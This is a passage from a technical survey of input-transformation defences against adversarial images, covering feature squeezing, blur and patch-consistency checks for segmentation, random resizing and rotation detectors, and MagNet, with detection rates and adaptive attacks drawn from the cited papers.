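| 2 × 2 median | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Non-local means | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| **Attacked, as received** | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | |
| 5-bit colour | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 2 × 2 median | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.70 |
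| Non-local means | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

For the attacked picture, the median filter gives a distance of |0.03 − 0.86| + |0.95 − 0.10| + |0.02 − 0.04| = 1.70. This is the largest of the three distances and exceeds the threshold, so the detector flags the picture. The untouched picture scores 0.40 and passes. Non-local means also restored the label "cat" on the attacked picture, but its distance of 0.98 alone would not have caused the detector to flag it.

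Taking the maximum selects the most effective squeezer on an attacked image, but on a clean image it selects the one that did the most damage. Using a single threshold for all the squeezers makes this worse. On CIFAR-10, the 5-bit squeezer alone needed a threshold of only 0.33 to keep false alarms near 5%, and the non-local filter needed 0.29. In the joint detector, a change from either must exceed 1.14 to flag an image, because the median filter changes the output on some clean images by that much. Xu and colleagues suggest separate thresholds as future work.

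### What the detector caught

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues attacked the first 100 test images that the network classified correctly. They used a seven-layer network for MNIST, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10, and a MobileNet, a small design common on phones, for ImageNet. They count eleven attacks. FGSM, BIM and DeepFool are untargeted. JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks each count twice because they were run with two targets, the next class in the list and the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

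They excluded DeepFool on MNIST because it made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet because their computer ran out of memory. That left ten attacks on MNIST, eleven on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet. They added as many clean images as adversarial ones, set the threshold on half of the data and tested on the other half.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezers | 1-bit, 2 × 2 median | 5-bit, 2 × 2 median, non-local 13-3-2 | 5-bit, 2 × 2 median, non-local 11-3-4 |
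| Threshold | 0.0029 | 1.1402 | 1.2128 |
| Detection rate | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| False positive rate | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |
| ROC-AUC | 99.44% | 95.74% | 94.24% |

The thresholds show how much easier detection is on MNIST. Squeezing barely changes the network's output on a clean digit, so the detector can flag a difference as small as 0.0029. On the colour datasets, the threshold has to be about 1.1 or 1.2, so the detector often accepts an image even when squeezing changes its label.

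Combining squeezers helped most on MNIST, where the best single squeezer detected 90.3% of the successful attacks. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone detected 83.6%, and the other two squeezers added less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, they added about four points. With these settings, the median filter accounts for most of the detection on the two colour datasets.

Detection rates differ widely between attacks, which the overall rates do not show. The rates for each attack are in per cent, with the "next class" target first where there are two.

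| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 20.8 | 43.4 |
| BIM | 97.9 | 55.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4 | 78.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 100, 100 | 98.1, 100 | 97.9, 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 91.5, 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 91.1, 93.8 | 98.1, 100 | 98.2, 100 |
| JSMA | 100, 100 | 83.7, 88.5 | – |

Six of the eleven attacks are versions of Carlini-Wagner, which the detector handles well, so the average partly reflects the choice of attacks. If all attackers used FGSM, the method in the test that needs the least computation, the detector would miss about four in five successful attacks on CIFAR-10. Each of these figures comes from only about 50 test images, but the gap between 20.8% and 100% is too wide to be due to chance.

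### Why the oldest attacks were the hardest to detect

The results for FGSM and BIM surprised Xu and colleagues. They suspect that these attacks make larger perturbations than the more refined ones, while squeezing works best on small perturbations. This fits the results on CIFAR-10, where FGSM's perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.86, about twice that of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack.

It does not fit BIM. On CIFAR-10, the BIM perturbations were smaller than those of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack in both the L∞ norm (0.008 against 0.012 to 0.014) and the L2 norm (0.37 against 0.45 to 0.53). Yet the detector caught only 55% of the BIM images, compared with at least 98% of the Carlini-Wagner images.

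Whether the attack is targeted may matter more. On both colour-image datasets, the three untargeted attacks have the three lowest detection rates. A targeted attack often has to push the image into a class it doesn't resemble, and squeezing may easily undo that. An untargeted attack can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, perhaps one the network already scored fairly high, so the squeezed image may stay in that class. This is only a guess, since the attacks also differ in other ways.

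The high threshold also contributes. On CIFAR-10, FGSM fooled the network on 85 of 100 images. After median smoothing, the network classified 38 of the 100 correctly, so the filter corrected at least 23 of the 85, or 27%. The same filter flagged only 18.8% of the successful FGSM examples in the test half. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that in some cases smoothing corrected the label while the score stayed below the threshold.

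### Attackers who know about the squeezers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, used feature squeezing to test whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They took 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, kept the ones the network classified correctly, and searched for altered versions that fooled the network despite the squeezers. The search succeeded on every image against each of the defences below, so the table gives the average L2 size of the perturbation needed.

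| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter (3 × 3 on MNIST, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Detector combining both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing gave no protection against an attacker who expected it. Gradients pass through a median filter, so the attacker can treat it as another layer of the network when searching for a perturbation. A 5 × 5 filter on MNIST made the attack easier, with an average perturbation of 0.61, presumably because blurred digits are harder to tell apart.

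Rounding obstructs the search for adversarial images because its output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Wiyatno and colleagues list this form of gradient masking as "shattered gradients". But a search that ignored the rounding step still found images that remained adversarial after rounding.

The table gives the smallest perturbations that He and colleagues found, but smaller ones may exist. For colour reduction on CIFAR-10, they must. An image that beats the combined detector has to keep its wrong label when its colours are reduced, so it should also beat colour reduction alone. The true minimum for colour reduction therefore can't be much above the combined detector's 0.601, and the 0.945 in the table reflects a less effective search.

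The CIFAR-10 result also shows how completely an attacker can defeat the comparison. The successful adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the untouched photographs. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the attacked images looked more consistent on average than the clean ones.

Xu and colleagues replied in the NDSS paper that the detector in that test was an earlier version with a threshold of 0.3076, about a hundred times higher than the 0.0029 they had since adopted for MNIST. They ran the same attack on their newer MNIST detector, using code from He and colleagues.

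| Attack on the MNIST detector | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited perturbation | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| No pixel changed by more than 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Randomised filter, unlimited perturbation | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Randomised filter, attacker allows for it | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

The attack took about 20 seconds per digit, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. But the reply's main argument is that the attack needs large perturbations. It almost never succeeded when perturbations were limited to 0.3, a common choice for MNIST.

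The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it applies an L∞ limit to an attack that minimises the L2 norm. L2 attacks on MNIST often change a few pixels heavily. In the paper's main experiment, the ordinary L2 Carlini-Wagner examples had average largest pixel changes of 0.66 and 0.73, and Xu and colleagues accepted those as adversarial examples. The adaptive untargeted examples had an average L2 size of 2.80, slightly below the 2.87 and 3.22 of the ordinary targeted ones. Clipping the adaptive attack to 0.3 shows that this particular attack fails within that limit, but an attack designed to stay within 0.3 from the start might do better, and the paper did not test one.

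The randomised filter drew its black-and-white cut-off from a normal distribution around 0.5, so an attacker couldn't know it in advance. This lowered the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%, but the rate rose to 46.5% when the attack took three possible cut-offs into account. When that attack targeted the least likely class, it succeeded slightly more often than with no randomness. However, it needed larger perturbations, a trade-off that Athalye and colleagues also found with random rotations and rescaling.

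The reply covers only MNIST. Xu and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on their CIFAR-10 or ImageNet detectors because they had no version of non-local means that worked with the attack code.

### Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

An attacker may not need to know about the detector to evade it. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, strengthened known attacks on the undefended network, either by requiring a more confident misclassification or by allowing larger changes to the image. They tested 100 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 against the joint detectors, using the thresholds from the NDSS paper.

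On MNIST, the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack at its original strength got no images past the detector. At the highest strength tested, it succeeded on 87% of images when untargeted and 97% to 100% when targeted. On CIFAR-10, it eventually reached 100% in every case. A variant that also keeps the sum of the pixel changes small did about as well with high confidence and better with low confidence. The paper says each attack came near 100%, but a targeted iterative version of FGSM reached only 67% to 78% on MNIST.

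A mild transformation can undo an attack that only just succeeds, as with the minimum perturbations in the foveation tests. A stronger attack moves the image further into the wrong class, so the squeezed copy keeps the wrong label and the two outputs agree. The high detection rates for Carlini-Wagner in the original experiments were therefore partly due to the attack's low strength setting.

Higher success rates required larger perturbations. For the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, raising the success rate from 32% to 96% increased the average L2 size from 0.27 to 1.42. Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, but they support this with sample pictures rather than a test on people. They concede that the strongest iterative FGSM images on MNIST are clearly distorted. All the MNIST attacks that beat the detector changed some pixels by well over 0.3, so they exceed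 the limit that Xu and colleagues set in their reply.

However, the 32% success rate on CIFAR-10 did not require a stronger attack. Sharma and Chen measured it at the lowest confidence setting they tested, which they took from the original squeezing experiments, and the average perturbation was no larger than in those experiments. The original experiments used only targeted versions of this L2 attack, though, and the detector caught every successful example from them on CIFAR-10. This supports the suspicion that squeezing is weaker against untargeted attacks.

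### Choosing the filter to suit the image

A fixed squeezer can be too strong for one kind of image and too weak for another. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, therefore choose the filter according to the image's entropy, a measure of how varied its brightness levels are:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of pixels with brightness level i, out of 256 possible levels. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all levels equally has an entropy of 8. For a colour image, the method averages the entropies of the three channels.

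The method reduces images with an entropy below 4, such as handwritten digits, to two brightness levels. It uses four levels for images with an entropy between 4 and 5, and six for more complex images. It also smooths the most complex group with a cross-shaped averaging filter, then gives each pixel either its rounded value or its smoothed value, whichever is closer to the original.

The decision rule is also simpler, because the detector flags an image if the filter changes its label and needs no threshold. The NDSS version of feature squeezing sets its threshold using only clean images, so Liang and colleagues' criticism that it needs adversarial examples for this step is fair only for an early version. However, comparing labels raises false alarms on images the network is unsure about. The network labelled one photograph of mixed fruit "pineapple" with only 19.55% confidence, and mild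 filtering changed the label to "lemon".

They tuned the filter on FGSM examples alone, then tested it on 21,673 adversarial examples from FGSM, DeepFool and two of the Carlini-Wagner attacks. It detected 95.00% of them and falsely flagged 2.13% of clean images. The paper's headline figure of 96.39% is an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

Most of the examples behind these totals came from MNIST. On ImageNet photographs attacked with FGSM or DeepFool, the false positive rate was between 5% and 9%. The detector detected 89.6% of FGSM examples when each pixel changed by one brightness step, and 78.9% when it changed by two. Both figures are far above the 43.4% for feature squeezing, but the networks differ and the ImageNet test covered only three classes (zebra, panda and cab). The test also left out L0 attacks. Liang and colleagues say filtering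 cannot easily undo such heavy changes without damaging the picture, but the median filter handled them well in the squeezing experiments.

When the attacker knew about the filter, a Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 67.37% of 1,000 MNIST digits. Liang and colleagues present this as an improvement over other detectors, which similar attacks had beaten almost every time. The failures on the remaining third may be due more to limits in the attack's search than to the strength of the defence. On digits, the filter is much like the 1-bit squeezer, and He and colleagues had beaten a detector that combined that squeezer with a median filter on every digit they tried. Their test used a different network, but the result makes it hard to treat the failed attacks on Liang and colleagues' filter as evidence of robustness.

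### Feature squeezing as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use feature squeezing to judge new detectors, often in a simplified form. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reduces it to a single 2 × 2 median filter and sets the threshold to allow a 20% false positive rate, four times the original target. Dropping the other squeezers matters less on colour images, where the median filter accounted for most of the original detector's performance. On MNIST, the median filter alone detected 86.8% of attacks, compared with 98.15% for the joint detector. The looser threshold makes detection easier in both cases, so results from this baseline aren't comparable with the rates in the NDSS paper.

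Researchers have also applied feature squeezing to models that answer questions about images. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies attacks that take effect when a model compresses its internal representation of an image to save computation. The paper's version of feature squeezing, used as a baseline, transforms the image and measures how much more or less correct the model's answer becomes. In a comparison of four attacks, this baseline detected the paper's own attack about as well as one of the others. A detector based on internal features did worse on the paper's own attack than on that same other attack. The baseline is useful for research, but an operator couldn't deploy it as a detector because scoring correctness requires knowing the right answer.

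Xu and colleagues suggested lossy compression, such as JPEG, as another possible squeezer. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) builds a detector on a similar idea, comparing a "raw" network with a "JPEG" one. Under an FGSM attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02, the raw network was 62.72% accurate and the JPEG network 81.59%. Compression evidently makes this attack less effective, but FGSM is a weak test of what a determined attacker could do.

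Other recent detectors examine the network's internal layers instead of transforming its input. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that checks for inconsistencies between layers, and reports an ROC-AUC of 97.60% for FGSM on ImageNet without training on that attack. Feature squeezing did worst on FGSM, so a different approach has the most to add there. However, the networks and attack settings differ, and the 2025 test used standard attacks.

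*Protego* (2025), which presents a detector for vision transformers, describes feature squeezing as one of several older detectors that generalise poorly and struggle against adaptive attacks. Experiments since 2017 support both criticisms, although the evidence on adaptive attacks comes almost entirely from small images.

Recent evaluations also test detectors more strictly than feature squeezing was first tested. *Learning to Verify* (2026) attacks each detector it compares using that detector's own score, with the threshold set for 5% false positives. Detectors based on the network's confidence or internal features missed substantially more of these attacks than the paper's new method did. Neither the NDSS paper nor its early critics attacked the full three-squeezer detector on colour images within a fixed budget, which would be the equivalent test for feature squeezing.

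## Scaling and blurring: does the answer hold at another resolution?

Xiao and colleagues tested a detector that compares the network's output on a street scene with its output on a blurred copy. They call the blurring "scaling", but it doesn't change the image's dimensions. They used this detector as a baseline for another that compares overlapping parts of an image. Other researchers have resized, rotated and shifted images to protect classifiers.

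### Measuring agreement between two maps

Because segmentation labels every pixel, two maps of the same scene can agree in one corner and disagree in another. Xiao and colleagues measured their agreement with the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, this divides the number of pixels that both maps assign to the class by the number that at least one of them does, and then averages the results:

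mIoU = (1/C) Σ_i n_ii / (Σ_j n_ij + Σ_j n_ji − n_ii)

Here n_ij is the number of pixels labeled class i in the first map and class j in the second, and C is the number of classes that appear in both maps.

Suppose the first map of a 100-pixel region has 70 pixels of road and 30 of car, and the second map is the same except that it labels 10 of the road pixels "car". The score for road is 60/70, or 0.86, and the score for car is 30/40, or 0.75, so the mIoU is 0.80. Identical maps score 1. The detector flags an image when the mIoU is too low.

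### Blurring street scenes

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. The weight of a pixel at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation in pixels. Xiao and colleagues used σ values of 0.5, 3 and 5. At 0.5, a pixel's old value makes up about 62% of its new one, compared with about 1.8% at 3 and 0.6% at 5. A strong blur averages away changes that vary from pixel to pixel but leaves a road or a bus recognisable.

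The attacks targeted two segmentation networks, a dilated residual network (DRN) and a deep layer aggregation network (DLA). Both were trained on images at varying scales, which should help them tolerate blur. The first attack, dense adversary generation (DAG), changes the image step by step until most pixels receive the labels the attacker wants. The second, Houdini, optimises a substitute for the task's accuracy measure.

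In each case, the attacker wanted the network to output a particular map. On Cityscapes, the map was either a picture of Hello Kitty or a single class across the whole image. On BDD100K, it was either Hello Kitty or a real street without cars, an output that would be dangerous for a self-driving car in traffic.

The next table gives the blur detector's ROC-AUC on BDD100K, in per cent. The static column shows the range across both attacks and both targets.

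| Network and blur (σ) | Static attacks | Adaptive DAG, empty street | Adaptive DAG, Hello Kitty | Adaptive Houdini, empty street | Adaptive Houdini, Hello Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN, 0.5 | 96–100 | 69 | 89 | 46 | 91 |
| DRN, 3 | 100 | 31 | 89 | 1 | 48 |
| DRN, 5 | 100 | 8 | 84 | 0 | 36 |
| DLA, 0.5 | 88–99 | 89 | 90 | 80 | 58 |
| DLA, 3 | 100 | 66 | 88 | 11 | 26 |
| DLA, 5 | 98–100 | 32 | 78 | 2 | 12 |

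The blur separates static attacks from clean images almost perfectly, but it fails against many adaptive ones. As with the median filter, an attacker can treat the blur as one more layer of the network and optimise the image through it.

Many of the results against adaptive attacks are far below chance. An AUC of 0% means that every adversarial image agreed with its blurred copy better than any clean image did. The strongest blur gave the worst results here, although it was among the best settings against static attacks. This is probably because heavy blur erases small objects from clean scenes, which lowers their agreement scores, while the adaptive attacker has built an image that yields the same false map before and after blurring. Flagging images with unusually high agreement might catch some of these attacks, but the attacker could then aim for the agreement typical of clean images.

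The adaptive attacker could make fairly large changes to an image. Xiao and colleagues capped the root-mean-square change at 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 15 brightness steps out of 255, because they considered anything larger very visible. Their results don't show how well the blur would work against much fainter perturbations. They also claim that the attack works without exact knowledge of the blur's strength, but in the experiments they describe, the attacker and the detector used the same three values of σ.

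### Comparing overlapping patches

The detector that Xiao and colleagues prefer compares two views of the same area:

1. Choose a random square of 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Choose a second square of the same size, between 32 and 64 pixels further along in each direction.
3. Run the network on each square separately.
4. Cut both maps down to the area the squares share, which is roughly 77% to 88% of each.
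5. Calculate the mIoU of the two cut-down maps.
6. Repeat this for K pairs of squares, average the scores, and flag the image if the average falls below a threshold set on clean images.

A segmentation network labels a pixel partly by its surroundings, and the attacker has fitted the perturbation to the whole image. The method cuts out a square, which changes the surroundings and weakens the perturbation's effect.

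Xiao and colleagues also ran the network on many squares containing the same pixel and calculated the entropy of the labels that pixel received, which is 0 if the label never changes. On clean images, the high values lay along the outlines of objects, where labelling is hard anyway. Adversarial images had higher entropy.

On BDD100K, a single pair of squares gave an AUC of 95% to 100% against static attacks. With 50 pairs, the AUC against adaptive attacks was 99% or 100% in seven of the eight combinations of network, attack and target. In the eighth, Houdini with the Hello Kitty target on DLA, it was 93%, while the strongest blur gave 12%.

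Some supporting results in the supplement look unreliable. DRN's results with squares of random size are identical on Cityscapes and BDD100K, including the error margins, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The supplement also reports a 100% detection rate on BDD100K with a false positive rate of 95%. This must be a typo for 5%, because the threshold was meant to pass at least 95% of clean images.

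### How much protection the random patches give

Xiao and colleagues attribute the result to randomness, since an attacker can't prepare for every possible pair of squares. A Cityscapes image measures 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, which allows more than 600 million pairs. But that number overstates the attacker's difficulty, because squares a few pixels apart show nearly the same thing, and a perturbation that works on a modest sample of them may work on most of the others. Athalye and colleagues had already used this kind of sampling to build perturbations that survived random rotations and rescalings.

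The adaptive attack allowed for the randomness by working on the whole image and K newly drawn squares at every step. Its failure is therefore evidence that the patch check is harder to evade than a blur. However, the attack ran for only about 300 steps, roughly three times the average for the static attacks, and a longer or better search might have succeeded.

Detection was also easier because every attack tried to replace the map of the entire scene, so the results from different squares could differ in many places. Hiding one pedestrian would require changing far less of the map, and averaging over the classes and squares might dilute the differences that remained.

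Later work supports this concern. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) tested the patch check on attacks including ones that perturb static parts of a scene to make the network mislabel moving objects elsewhere. It reports that with such local attacks, the consistency between patches is much closer to that of clean images. However, the test used patches of 256 × 256 pixels, which may have put the check at a disadvantage. Xiao and colleagues had avoided patches smaller than 384 pixels because they reduce accuracy even on clean images.

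*Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) similarly criticizes Xiao and colleagues for testing only attacks that aim at a fixed map. It also objects to the amount of computation, since fifty pairs of squares require 100 runs of the network for each image, which is a lot for a car processing video. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019) instead generates a new image from the predicted map and compares it with the original, which takes one pass through the segmentation network and one through the generator.

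A stronger adaptive test of the patch check would help settle how robust it is. *ADC* (2021) studies adaptive attacks on consistency checks, but for object detection rather than segmentation. It claims to be the first such study, overlooking the one by Xiao and colleagues.

The patch check may not work as well for classification. Two overlapping squares of a street scene give around 200,000 pairs of labels to compare, and an attacker has to make most of them agree. Two crops of a photograph give only two lists of class probabilities, which are probably much easier to make agree.

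### Cropping and rescaling photographs

Guo, Rana and colleagues tested cropping with rescaling on ImageNet classification in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2017). They took 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from each 224 × 224 image, enlarged them to full size, and averaged the network's predictions. Each crop covers 16% of the picture, so enlarging it can make an object two and a half times as wide and tall. Unlike the object crops in the foveation experiments, random crops don't require anyone to mark where the object is.

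The attacker knew the network but not the transformation. Without a defence, FGSM fooled the network on 80% to 90% of images, and the other attacks did so on nearly all of them. Averaging over the crops gave the right answer for 40% to 60% of the attacked images, compared with a maximum of 76% for clean ones.

Guo and colleagues also tried two more elaborate transformations. Total variation minimisation discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits the rest. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million clean patches. At first, the network classified 30% to 40% of attacked images correctly with these transformations, which was worse than with cropping. Cropping had an advantage because the network had been trained on random crops but not on images altered by either of the other two methods.

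They then trained networks on transformed images and let the attacker use those networks, but the attacker still did not know the transformation applied at test time. The L2 norm of the perturbations averaged 6% of the image's norm. The next table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
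| FGSM | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

The transformations beat adversarial training on the last three attacks partly because of the setup. The attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but only part of the other defences, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge gave the transformations an advantage. That network had also trained only on single-step FGSM examples, which explains why it did well on FGSM and poorly on the other attacks.

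Cropping lowers accuracy on clean images from 76% to 65.4%, so at least one clean image in ten changes from a right label to a wrong one. A detector that compared the label for the whole image with the averaged label for the crops would falsely flag each of these images.

Guo and colleagues argue that a strong transformation should be both random and hard to differentiate, so that an attacker can't send gradients through it. They expect median filtering to be weak because it is easy to differentiate. Cropping and rescaling is random but also easy to differentiate, so it meets only one of their two criteria.

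### Resizing by a few pixels

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, changed the image far less. Their defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame and fills the border with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns, and the network does not need retraining.

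The test used 5,000 ImageNet images that four networks all classified correctly. The table shows the accuracy of one of these networks, Inception-v3, in per cent. In the last two columns, the attacker knows about the resizing and optimises the perturbation against one pattern or 21 at once. The last column covers 500 of the images.

| Attack | No defence | Static attacker | One pattern | 21 patterns |
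|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, largest step | 33.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepFool | 0 | 98.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 62.9 |

These results also give a rough estimate of how well resizing would work as a detector that flags every image whose label changes. The defence lowered clean accuracy from 100% to 97.3%, so the false positive rate would be 2.7%, though probably higher on ordinary photographs, since this test excluded difficult ones. The detector would catch at least 96.9% of the static Carlini-Wagner images, because that many regained their correct label. For the FGSM images that fooled the network, the lower bound is only 29%. Feature squeezing had the same difficulty with FGSM.

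Resizing the images from 330 to 331 pixels restored 97.8% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 99.4% of the DeepFool images. This hardly changes the size of an object, but the new pixels gradually shift out of line with the old ones across the width of the picture, and those that fall between two old pixels take a mixture of both. This probably disrupts a perturbation fitted to exact pixel positions.

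DeepFool may be too weak a test, however. A random change in brightness, which doesn't move any pixels, restored 79.4% of its images. The same change made almost no difference against the largest FGSM perturbations, where accuracy was 33.2%, compared with 33.0% without a defense.

Xie and colleagues combined random resizing with an adversarially trained network and came second among 107 defences in a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine learning conference. Their defence scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone. The competition tested every defence on the same adversarial images, so the attackers had not tailored the images to this one.

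The experiment with 21 patterns is more informative about a determined attacker. Preparing for just 21 of the 12,528 patterns, less than 0.2%, reduced accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner images from 96.9% to 62.9%, even though the defence almost always drew a pattern the attacker had not used. A large number of patterns gives little protection if a perturbation that works on a few of them also works on many others. Xie and colleagues considered it computationally impossible to attack all the patterns together, but Wiyatno and colleagues note that later work disputed this.

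Resizing can itself make an attack possible. Many downscaling methods read only some of an image's pixels, so an attacker can build an image that shows one thing at full size and another at the size the network receives. A detector that makes its transformed copies from the small version will miss the attack, because all of the copies contain the hidden picture.

### Rotated and shifted copies

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation*, Tian, Yang and Cai (2018) built a detector that makes 45 copies of each image by combining nine shifts of up to two pixels with five rotation angles. The angles ranged from −30 to 30 degrees on MNIST and from −50 to 50 on CIFAR-10. The classifier produces ten logits for each copy, and a second, small network takes all 450 logits as input and classifies the image as adversarial or normal.

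This detector trains on adversarial examples, so it loses one of the advantages of the simple comparison. It still seems to generalise fairly well. After training only on Carlini-Wagner examples, it detected 97% to 99% of FGSM examples and 99.9% of iterative FGSM examples. It also detected nearly 99% of static Carlini-Wagner attacks. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) wrongly cites that figure as a result against an attacker who knows the detector.

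The detector caught almost nothing when the attacker knew how it worked. Tian and colleagues found that this attack needed larger perturbations, with the average L2 size rising from 1.94 to 2.55 at the lowest confidence setting and from 3.29 to 7.64 at a higher one. The attack also took about 75 seconds per image instead of 4, because it had to run the classifier on all 45 copies at each step.

They then varied each angle at random by up to 5 degrees. This raised the detection rate on MNIST to 85% at the lowest confidence setting and to around 70% overall. If the attacker knew the exact angles, the rate dropped back to zero. The attack seems to have fitted each image to one draw of the angles, and the detector tested it on another. Tian and colleagues do not report an attack averaged over many draws, so the 85% applies to an attacker who knows the angles are random but does little to account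 for it.

Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, detect adversarial images without training a second network. They borrow from metamorphic testing, a way to test software when the correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether it does. Here, a slight rotation should barely change the network's confidence in its label. In one example, rotating an attacked image by half a degree cut the confidence in "submarine" from about 73% to about 13%.

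The detector applies 60 gradually stronger versions of a transformation and measures the change in confidence at each step. It flags the image if any change is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean change for clean images. Mekala and colleagues tested this on 2,000 new images from 15 ImageNet classes, mostly maritime and military, such as lighthouses and container ships.

| Transformation | Adversarial images detected | Clean images passed |
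|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 79.3% | 97% |
| Scaling | 85.3% | 100% |
| Shear (slanting the image) | 90.0% | 100% |
| Shifting | 93.7% | 100% |

These rates come from an easier test than feature squeezing's much worse rate against FGSM on ImageNet, with 15 classes instead of 1,000 and FGSM as the only attack. Mekala and colleagues describe the attack as white-box because the attacker knew the classifier, but the attacker did not adapt the attack to the detector.

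The perfect record on clean images is also hard to reconcile with the detection rule. For the smallest shift, the cut-off is about 11 percentage points, yet the confidence for one of the clean images used to set it changed by 75 points. The rule would wrongly flag that image at the first step, and the other 59 steps can only add false alarms. The detector would be very unlikely to pass every clean image in a new set unless it applied a looser rule than the paper describes.

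Liu and colleagues compared geometric changes like these with noise, smoothing, colour reduction and compression, using FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet. They concluded that no single transformation detects every kind of attack. Their detector, AdvJudge, uses a trained network to combine the scores from nine transformations, and it detected substantially more attacks than any single one. Feature squeezing simply takes the largest score, which had added little on colour images, so the gain may come from learning how much weight to give each score. That learning again requires adversarial examples, and they trained and tested AdvJudge on the same three attacks.

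## MagNet: denoising with a trained autoencoder

Crops, blurs and colour reduction apply rules written in advance. MagNet, which Meng and Chen presented at the computer security conference CCS in 2017, instead uses a network trained to transform images. It learns only from ordinary images, so it needs no adversarial examples, and it requires no change to the classifier it protects.

### The manifold assumption

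A handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Real digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, size and stroke thickness, so they should lie on or near a lower-dimensional surface, called a manifold. Meng and Chen assume that the normal images for any task lie on such a manifold, and that adversarial examples very probably lie off it.

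On this view a classifier can go wrong for two reasons. It gives a digit label even to an image far from the manifold, such as a picture with no digit in it, because it can't reject an input. It may also misclassify an image close to the manifold, because it was trained only on images on the manifold and generalises poorly just outside it. MagNet uses detectors to reject distant images and a "reformer" to move nearby ones back towards the manifold. It is named after a magnet, which pulls in nearby iron particles but can't move distant ones.

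Nobody can write down the manifold of digits or photographs, so MagNet approximates it with an autoencoder. An encoder turns the image x into an internal representation, and a decoder turns that back into an image, ae(x). Training minimises the mean squared error over N normal images:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖x − ae(x)‖₂²

An autoencoder that has learned the manifold of normal images well should reproduce a normal image closely. Meng and Chen expect it to reproduce an adversarial image less closely, and to output an image nearer the manifold.

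Meng and Chen discourage MagNet's autoencoders from copying their input by adding random noise to the training images. Designers often prevent copying by making the internal representation small, but MagNet's autoencoders are hardly restricted in this way. On CIFAR-10, the hidden layers have three filters each and keep the full resolution, so each holds as many numbers as the colour image. The network has just three layers of 3 × 3 filters, so each output pixel depends on only a 7 × 7 patch of the input. It therefore can't learn what a whole cat looks like, and is probably closer to a smoothing filter tuned to photographs than to a model of the manifold of photographs.

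### One image through the system

Suppose an attacker has altered a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". MagNet first runs the photograph through an autoencoder and measures the reconstruction error:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖_p

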